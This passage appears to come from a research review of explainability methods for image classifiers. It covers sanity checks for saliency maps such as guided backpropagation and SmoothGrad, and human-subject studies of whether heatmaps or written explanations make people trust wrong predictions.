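Each g is a new sample of random noise, with a separate value for every pixel. Suppose a pixel on the object has gradients of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 in four noisy copies, and a background pixel has 0.8, −0.7, 0.6 and −0.7. In the first copy, the two pixels look about equally important. Their averages over the four copies are 0.75 and 0, so the background pixel disappears from the smoothed map.

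This is an improvement if the background values are meaningless fluctuations. But the background pixel strongly affected the score in every copy, and it vanishes from the average only because the direction of its effect kept changing. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially in the shuffled-label test, so the method is sensitive to what a network has learned, but this does not show that the averaging removed only error. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that noise might affect some textures more than others, and they saw the greatest improvement for objects on a uniform background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps, still describes the origin of the noise as uncertain.

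Converting numbers into colors also requires choices, which Smilkov and colleagues found could greatly affect the impression a map gives. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the largest value is 100 and the object's pixels are around 2, a linear scale shows the object at 2% of full brightness and the map looks almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore capped the values at the 99th percentile. If that cap is 2, the object turns white, but a viewer can no longer distinguish a pixel with a value of 2 from one of 100.

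Multiplying by the input can also hide pixels that matter. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a black ball on a white background. If black is stored as zero, the map will never highlight the ball.

Software usually stretches each map to fill the whole color scale, which hides how large its values are. After stretching, (0, 0, 0.003, 0.002) and (0, 0, 3, 2) look identical. This matters for integrated gradients, because the values add up to the difference between the class scores of the photograph and the baseline. In Sundararajan and Taly's experiment, this total approached zero as they randomized the network, but the stretched maps didn't show the decline.

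### How guided backpropagation redraws the input

An ordinary gradient calculation carries a signal backward from the class score to the pixels. At each unit that sets negative values to zero, the signal passes only if the unit was active on the image. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

new signal = old signal, if the unit was active and the old signal is positive; otherwise 0

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie et al.) proves that this small change makes the method approximately recover the input image when applied to a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

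An example with invented numbers shows how. A patch of an image has two pixels, (1, 0). Two filters have weights (1, 1), two have (1, −1), and the others have a negative first weight. Only the first four respond to the patch. Each class score then gives those four filters its own weights:

| | Weights of the four active filters | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 1, −2, 1, −1 | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) |
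| Dog score | −1, 3, −4, 3 | (1, 3) | (6, 0) |

The gradient sums the filters, each multiplied by its positive or negative weight, and the result differs between the classes. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights. The remaining filters all responded to the patch, so they point roughly toward it, and their sum has the same proportions as the patch. After scaling, the cat and dog maps are identical. The numbers here balance exactly by design, but with many random filters they balance approximately.

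A large number of filters is realistic because each covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a network whose filters cover three by three pixels in three colors needs at most about a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. A network without such local filters produced worse pictures with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

In a trained VGG-16, a widely used photograph classifier, the filters blocked some patches, often plain background, so guided backpropagation recovered only part of the image. This makes the picture cleaner and more like an explanation. But the maps hardly changed when computed for a different class. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would not notice, which made the network call it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation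 map stayed almost the same.

Related methods have a similar weakness. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that modify the backward calculation and found that only DeepLIFT responded properly to changes in the later layers. Several of the others pass back only positive values, which amounts to multiplying by a series of matrices without negative entries, and this pulls different starting vectors toward the same direction.

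Suppose each layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). A signal for "cat" that starts as (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and then (41, 40). A signal for "dog" that starts as (0, 1) becomes (40, 41) after the same four layers. The two resulting maps look alike, even though the signals started at opposite extremes in the last layer, which distinguished the classes. Sixt and colleagues found this in practice with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the class score among the pixels. When they used the common version that keeps only positive contributions, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

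Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) interpret these maps more favorably in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They extended the recovery theorem to several methods under weaker assumptions and argue that the maps display the input information a network uses, not how important each pixel is. On this interpretation, a guided backpropagation map could show which parts of a photograph got through the network's filters, but it would still explain poorly why the network chose one class over another.

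### Did the tests use the wrong tasks?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could make a good method fail a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network that responds to any shape may be the same. The similarity would then come from the task, and would not show that the method ignores the weights. Standard photographs, which often contain a single centered object, could have the same effect.

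Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding, in which a common cause distorts a comparison. Here the common cause is the task, which determines both which images researchers use and what the trained network learns. To separate these influences, they average the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over all the tasks an image could have come from, including artificial ones.

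In one of their tasks, a network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing. Its guided backpropagation map of a complete digit clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they placed a rectangle or a circle next to some digits, and the map highlighted whichever of the two, shape or digit, the network had been trained to name. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network's map covered both pictures. Plain gradient maps also passed all these tests.

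These results refute the strongest version of the original finding, that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They fit the theory reasonably well, since trained filters determine which patches get through. But Yona and Greenfeld presented example maps without similarity scores, so their evidence also relies on visual inspection. They also compared networks trained on different tasks, not one network's maps for two classes. The experiments therefore leave open whether guided backpropagation can explain why a network classified an image as "panda" and not "busby."

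Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that if both methods pass once the task is suitable, the randomization test may be too easy to help anyone choose between them.

### Problems with measuring similarity

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that pure noise does extremely well on these tests. For each patch of two maps A and B, one factor of SSIM is:

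(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance, which measures how far the two patches vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returned new random noise on each run, the covariance would be about zero. With both variances at 0.04 and C = 0.001, the factor would be 0.001/0.081, or about 0.01, which indicates an almost complete change. Gradients in these networks resemble noise, so SSIM cannot distinguish a map that responds to the weights from one that is merely noisy.

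Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after researchers randomize part of a network. Randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones working as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, and a faithful map will leave the lake dark before and after randomization. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that skip layers. Randomizing one layer of ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have overstated the change in the network.

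Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map rated highest in 1,000 photographs and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomization test. This is limited evidence of faithfulness, because a map that only outlined the main object could also do well. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering parts of an image creates unnatural inputs and that the results depend on what researchers cover them with.

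They recommend using randomization only to test whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about intact lower layers also doesn't apply to a map that stays the same after every layer is randomized, since no trained weights remain.

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same map. In the photograph experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, Grad-CAM fell with the two failing methods on SSIM, although the researchers judged that it had passed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After randomization, the map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, out of a maximum of 1; this measure compares the directions of two lists of numbers. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected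 by chance.

This happens because smooth maps with only positive values tend to have high cosine similarity with each other. For instance, (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity above 0.99 even though their entries have opposite rankings.

Researchers still disagree about which measures to use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and edge directions and deliberately omits SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports SSIM, but treats the whole test as a supplementary check because of the problems Binder and colleagues identified.

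### Models whose reasoning is known

Randomization can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it highlights the right things. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested whether maps highlight the right things by using networks trained to follow rules chosen in advance. Each image was a black square that could contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box. Under one simple rule, the label depended only on the letter. Under a more complex rule, the label depended on the large box if the small box was present and on the letter otherwise.

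The researchers divided the possible combinations of objects into as many as 12 groups and checked that the networks were almost perfectly accurate on new images from each group. Because the images differed in controlled ways, the researchers could confirm that a network used the intended objects. They then measured what share of each map's total value fell on those objects, and counted the map as a success if the share was more than half.

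Under the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. The plain gradient was one of the methods that had most clearly passed the randomization tests, so a method can respond to a network's weights and still put most of its emphasis in the wrong place.

Every method did worse under the five complex rules. Only one method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded in all the groups, and only under one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In one image, the large box looked most important even for a network that used only the letter. Someone who did not know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps.

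The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a heatmap cannot show that the absence of an object mattered, as the absence of the small box did under the complex rule. These images are also much simpler than photographs, but that should have helped the methods. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, performance fell further.

### What a failure or a pass establishes

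A map that stays the same after full randomization is not evidence of what the network learned. In the bone-age example, a doctor could not use the guided backpropagation map to learn which bones the trained network relied on, because an untrained network gave the same map. This conclusion applies only to the combination of method, network, task and display that the researchers tested. As Chaszczewicz argues about Yona and Greenfeld's results, a failed randomization test shows that the network's structure was enough to produce a plausible map in that case, but it does not show that the method is always insensitive to the weights.

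If only some layers are random, a similar map is weaker evidence against the method, because the network's behavior may not have changed much. Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledge that a map unaffected by training could reveal something about the network's architecture. That would help someone study architectures, but not find out why a trained classifier made a mistake.

Passing a randomization test establishes less than failing one, since random static would also pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Low correlations after randomization show only that the highlighted regions depend on the weights, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats correlations below 0.5 as evidence that the regions "are indeed what the model sees." Grad-CAM passed the original tests, yet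 it highlighted large parts of the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had made invisible to their classifier. Researchers have tested separately, with human participants, whether maps that pass help people notice a model's errors.

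## Do convincing explanations make people trust wrong predictions?

People accept many wrong predictions, with or without an explanation. In controlled studies, adding a heatmap has usually made little difference to how often people accepted them. Written explanations misled doctors more than heatmaps did in the most careful comparison of the two.

### Four meanings of trust

Researchers who study trust in AI measure at least four things: whether people like an explanation, say they trust the model, follow its advice, and follow its advice when it is wrong. Liking and stated trust are opinions, which researchers usually collect with questionnaires. Following advice is behavior, and it does no harm when the advice is right. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish trust (psychological confidence in a system) from reliance (practical dependence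 on it).

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI advice strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which features mattered did not increase that influence. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

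Some studies cannot detect over-trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a pilot study that included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who agreed with it was right. The paper includes the caveat that agreeing with wrong advice would have different implications.

Even when people do follow wrong advice, the explanation may not be the reason. Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in a set of patients, and four groups of doctors examine the same patients with different kinds of help. The numbers are invented:

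| What the doctors see | Share of cases in which they diagnose pneumonia |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 20% |
| X-ray and prediction | 45% |
| X-ray, prediction and a random heatmap | 50% |
| X-ray, prediction and the model's heatmap | 60% |

The doctors would have made 20% of these mistaken diagnoses without any AI. Seeing the model's prediction adds 25 percentage points, which is trust in the AI's advice. Seeing the model's heatmap as well adds another 15, and only these 15 points are over-trust caused by the explanation. A random heatmap produces 5 of the 15, so those 5 come from having an explanation, whatever it shows. A researcher who tested only the doctors who saw the model's heatmap would find that they made the model's mistake 60% of the time, and might blame the heatmap for all of it.

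An explanation's effect on trust in correct predictions matters too. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of wrong predictions from 45% to 60% and acceptance of correct ones from 70% to 80%. Over 1,000 cases, if the model is right 90% of the time, people accept 90 more correct predictions and 15 more wrong ones. If it is right only half the time, they accept 50 more correct predictions and 75 more wrong ones. The same explanation helps with the first model and does harm with the second. Several of the studies below deliberately showed people many wrong predictions, so their separate results for correct and wrong predictions are more informative than overall accuracy.

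### Judging one explanation or choosing among four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed a standard way to test visual explanations on people. They ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 participants each, or 950 in all. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

The researchers tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores small regions of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence it counted. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that represent a class. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, while ProtoTree uses them to work through a decision tree. The researchers simplified both prototype explanations after pilot studies. The full ProtoTree model, for example, had 511 decision points, which overwhelmed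 the pilot participants.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The photographs showed either birds from 200 species or everyday objects from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

| Photographs and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
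| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants believed about 71% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. The explanations gave them only a little information about which predictions were right.

Kim and colleagues attribute the 60% to confirmation bias. A person who sees a single prediction can look for anything in the explanation that supports it, and usually finds something. The distinction task makes this harder by showing participants four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and asking them to choose the correct one. At most one of the four can be right, so participants can't simply agree with the model and have to compare the explanations.

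The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes in both tasks so that participants had to use the explanations. Otherwise, a participant who saw a photograph of a cat and the options "cat" and "toaster" could choose correctly without looking at the heatmaps. The bird photographs were a further precaution, since few people can tell 200 species apart.

In the distinction task, participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM on birds, they scored 71.2% when the model's first choice was right, but 26.4% when it was wrong. A related task asked participants which of the four classes the model had chosen. When the model was wrong about a bird, they still identified its choice from the Grad-CAM maps 53.6% of the time. The maps were therefore a better guide to what the model had predicted than to whether it was right. The same might be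 true of a faithful explanation of a mistake, so a low score in the distinction task does not prove that a map is unfaithful.

Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well its Grad-CAM heatmap located the object. Many researchers use plausibility in this narrow sense as a criterion, but it did not explain which participants found the heatmaps convincing or when.

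Participants liked having explanations. They would give them up only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk uses, such as driving. They rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good," and lowered the rating slightly after seeing their scores.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust a model, even when it is wrong. Their experiment cannot show that the explanations caused this trust, because no group saw predictions without explanations. Such a group would have been pointless in their design because the class names were hidden, which would have left participants with nothing to judge. They compared the results with chance instead. People might accept 60% of an unfamiliar system's wrong predictions simply because they expect it to be right most of the time. The study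 does show that all four kinds of explanation were poor at exposing errors.

### Random heatmaps and guesses about age

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Guessing age is a useful test because people and models are both fairly good at it and often disagree. The researchers randomly assigned about 83 people to each condition. Some guessed alone, some saw a model's prediction, and others saw the same prediction with one of three kinds of heatmap.

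The strong heatmaps came from the model that made the prediction and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. The spurious ones came from a different model, trained on photographs whose background brightness the researchers had changed according to the person's age. These heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face. The random heatmaps were blobs of color near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any model. The predictions always came from the strong model, so any difference between these three groups had to come from the heatmaps.

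| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| With the prediction | 8.4 |
| With the prediction and a strong heatmap | 8.0 |
| With the prediction and a spurious heatmap | 8.5 |
| With the prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but none of the heatmaps had a significant further effect. In another condition, the researchers introduced the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot. The average error in this condition was 8.0 years, the same as with the strong heatmaps, though the name and picture contained no information about how the model worked.

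Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the model's prediction, so in this report's terms they measured following advice. None of the heatmaps significantly changed how closely people followed the model, even for photographs on which it did badly. But when the model was wrong and a person would probably have guessed well without it, seeing the prediction itself tended to make the person's guess worse.

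Participants also rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed. The strong heatmaps scored 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05, and the random ones 4.71. Some people noticed that the explanation was bad but used the prediction anyway. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but that the ages sounded mostly correct. The bad explanation had little influence on this person because they were judging the prediction directly.

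The trial does not rule out an effect of heatmaps. It had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between conditions, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The confidence intervals for trust were also wide. Strong heatmaps could have moved people's guesses 1.08 years closer to the prediction, or random ones could have moved them 1.48 years further away. Either would be a change of 30% to 40%.

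Chu and colleagues' results are compatible with those of *HIVE*, because people may accept most of a model's mistakes when they see an explanation and about as many when they see only the prediction.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Doctors might be better at spotting a bad explanation for a chest X-ray than most people are at spotting one for a bird, because they know the subject better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Regulators had asked for explanations partly because they hoped clinicians would use them to catch a model's errors.

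Each clinician received descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause. The first two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' ordinary accuracy. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

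The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In one example, the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, where a clinician would not look for pneumonia.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
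|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

All changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. The biased predictions lowered accuracy substantially, and the heatmaps did not restore it. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher.

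This is strong evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, and fairly strong evidence that these heatmaps did not make them follow it much more. Any harm from the heatmaps was probably less than 3 points, compared with about 11 from the predictions. Jabbour suggests that clinicians did not benefit from the heatmaps because doing so requires understanding both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

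The biased model's heatmaps were not convincing in the usual sense, however, because they pointed to the wrong part of the body. Like Chu and colleagues' random heatmaps, they could show whether a bad explanation makes people more cautious, but not whether a heatmap that looked right would persuade clinicians to accept a wrong diagnosis. Chu and colleagues' strong heatmaps did highlight sensible parts of the face, and they had no significant effect on how closely people followed the predicted age, even when it was inaccurate.

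Other clinical studies also found that predictions mattered more than the accompanying heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

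### When a good explanation supports bad advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested sensible explanations of wrong predictions. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays and decided whether a condition suggested by the AI was present. They saw only the suggestion for 20 of the X-rays, a Grad-CAM heatmap with it for another 20, a written explanation with it for another 20, and both for the remaining 20. The participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

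Three radiologists rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained. An explanation could get a high rating even if it was unfaithful to the model or the model's diagnosis was wrong. In one case, the model wrongly predicted bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and these led participants to agree with the mistake.

When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The most direct evidence of over-trust comes from cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation was relatively accurate. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when they saw a written explanation than when they saw none. The AI's advice was the same in both conditions, so the increase is due to the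 explanation.

When a good explanation accompanied wrong advice, or a poor explanation accompanied correct advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with showing no explanation. But poor heatmaps also helped people notice wrong advice, while written explanations did not. The differences between the four conditions canceled out when the researchers averaged over all the cases, so reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the problem.

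Participants ranked written explanations highest and heatmaps lowest, slightly below having no explanation, even though heatmaps were safer than written explanations when the AI was wrong. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the systems were equally accurate. Kayser and colleagues suggest that fluent, assertive language may encourage trust because it seems human.

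Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar conflict between opinion and performance when 136 people judged a language model's answers to questions about a text. Some explanations highlighted words, and others were written. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally performed worse. The "dilemma" in the title is that a helpful explanation of a wrong answer can lower performance. But the correlation may come partly from the study's design, because the AI was right only half the time, which gave distrustful people an advantage whatever they thought of the explanations.

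A bad explanation can also lead people to reject good advice. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 students 19 logic puzzles with answers and written explanations from a simulated chatbot. The students were less accurate when a right answer came with an irrelevant explanation than when it came with a good one. Their confidence did not fall significantly, which suggests they did not notice the problem. The study is small and exploratory, but it shows why researchers should not treat every rejection of AI advice as healthy skepticism.

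A more recent survey compares more formats but is weaker evidence. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people about eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes around the suspicious area, written reports and chatbots. They describe the participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students. For each format, participants saw one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis. Across the formats, 50% trusted the wrong diagnoses.

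Participants rated heatmaps 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, lower than no explanation at all (3.24). Heatmaps were also associated with the most false diagnoses. Even the format participants liked best, a box with a written report, led to false diagnoses 32% of the time and partly false ones another 20%.

These figures cannot show which format causes the most over-trust. Each format had only one wrong case, so the X-ray shown with a heatmap may have been harder to diagnose. Wagner and Schlippe report no significance test for the diagnoses, and with 33 people and two cases per format, the 32% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. A false diagnosis may also come from confusion rather than trust in the AI. The 50% also doesn't show how many participants would have made the same mistakes without the explanations.

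### Does the picture itself persuade?

Psychologists had already studied whether scientific pictures, such as brain scans, make claims more believable. For *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) wrote short news articles about imaginary studies with obvious gaps in their reasoning. The conclusion of one was that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The article came with a brain image, a bar chart of the same result, or no picture. The text already described the result, so neither picture added information.

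McCabe and Castel asked 156 students to rate, from 1 to 4, whether the scientific reasoning in articles made sense. Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings, while adding a bar chart did not raise them. To check whether people were just impressed by a complex, colorful picture, they gave 128 more students two articles each, one with a brain image and the other with a similarly colorful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The article with the brain image again got higher ratings, but the difference meets the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction.

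The last experiment tested 108 students using a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. Adding a brain image made them more likely to agree with the article's conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel called small to medium. Other writers often described them as much larger.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this finding and had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the BBC experiment, which had shown the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. Combining their data with the original results, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

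Neuroscience language had a clearer effect than brain images. In five further experiments, Michael and colleagues repeated a study by Weisberg and colleagues in which people rated bad explanations of psychological findings. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to the text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Relative to the length of each scale, this was almost three times the effect of the picture. The articles with brain images already contained neuroscience language, so the picture may have added little because the words had already persuaded readers. Hook and Farah also found no special effect of brain images. Hook said in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society article (Munoz, 2013) that neuroscience may be unusually persuasive, but not necessarily because of its pictures.

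This resembles Kayser and colleagues' finding that written explanations misled doctors more than heatmaps did. The comparison is loose, because agreeing with a news article has no consequences, whereas a doctor has to make a decision about a patient. Viewers also understand the two kinds of picture differently. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain scan may be no more helpful than an ink blot to someone who does not know what the frontal lobes do. A doctor can connect a bright patch on a lung with a diagnosis, so a heatmap could persuade a doctor even if a brain scan has no such effect on a student.

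None of these experiments isolated the effect of a heatmap's visual appeal. Researchers could test it by showing two groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis and the same values, drawn as a colorful heatmap for one group and as a plain grid for the other.

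## Do visual explanations help people predict models and find errors?

Feature visualizations help people predict how a unit in a network will respond, but ordinary photographs have helped at least as much. Heatmaps have helped people catch a model's errors in some tasks but not others. They seem to work best when they highlight something a person can check.

### Synthetic images and photographs

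Three years after *Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of whether people could use feature visualizations to predict the activity of units inside a network. Their paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a form of forward simulation. For each question, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The example images were sometimes synthetic and sometimes photographs, and in a control condition participants saw no example images.

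The ten participants in the first experiment were all familiar with this type of network. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. When they were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs.

Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs, but the researchers reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. Synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as photographs did, so they may show patterns that no photograph contains. When the researchers stopped optimizing the synthetic images at the activation level typical of photographs, the images hardly resembled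 anything meaningful.

The 82% is close to an upper bound because the researchers designed the task to make people do as well as possible, and the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of a unit's range. In a second experiment with 23 people and a different selection of units, accuracy with the same display was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With one reference image instead of eighteen, accuracy fell to 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

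The second experiment found no significant difference between its 10 experts and 13 lay people (p = 0.44). With groups this small, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. A huge advantage for experts is therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

The same caution applies to the comparison of hand-picked and random units, which matters because published feature visualizations are often hand-picked. In the first experiment, each person judged only nine hand-picked units with each kind of reference image, so one answer changed a score by 11 percentage points. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59), but an analysis in their appendix that combined both image types found a significant advantage for hand-picked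 units (p = 0.035). They conclude that any effect is small, but ten participants are too few to establish this.

Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and their average rating was neutral. The researchers were often surprised that participants found the right answer.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Someone can choose correctly between two extreme photographs just by noticing that one of them contains a dog, as the reference images do. *Feature Visualization* had made the more precise claim that optimization isolates what causes a unit to respond. Dogs' eyes and faces nearly always appear together in photographs, so a synthetic image might show which of them the unit responds to.

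Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and placed a plain square over part of each. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk took part in each of five conditions.

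| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or partly blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |

People did better than chance even without reference images, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. Synthetic images raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the alternatives raised it by 6 or 7. The differences between the kinds of reference image were not significant. The margin of error was about 4 points, so synthetic images could have a small advantage, but the study provides no evidence of the special insight into causes that their supporters had claimed. Combining synthetic images with photographs, as researchers often do, did not help further.

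### How a network processes synthetic images

Synthetic images may be of limited help because networks process them differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. They ran photographs of a class and its feature visualization through the network and compared the activations in every layer. They rescaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

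Suppose that in one layer, the activations for two airplane photographs have a correlation of 0.50, and those for an airplane and a cat have a correlation of 0.30. If the activations for an airplane visualization have a correlation of 0.32 with those for airplane photographs, the visualization's rescaled similarity is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. In the real network, the similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Before that rise, the activations for a visualization of a cat resembled those for photographs of cats about as little as they resembled those for photographs of pizza.

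Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in low-level details. But the difference persisted in layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects, where a picture meant to explain how a network recognizes cats should have much in common with a cat. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion may be too strong, because Borowski and colleagues' participants used feature visualizations to predict responses to photographs. Borowski and colleagues also examined different units, which were in earlier layers.

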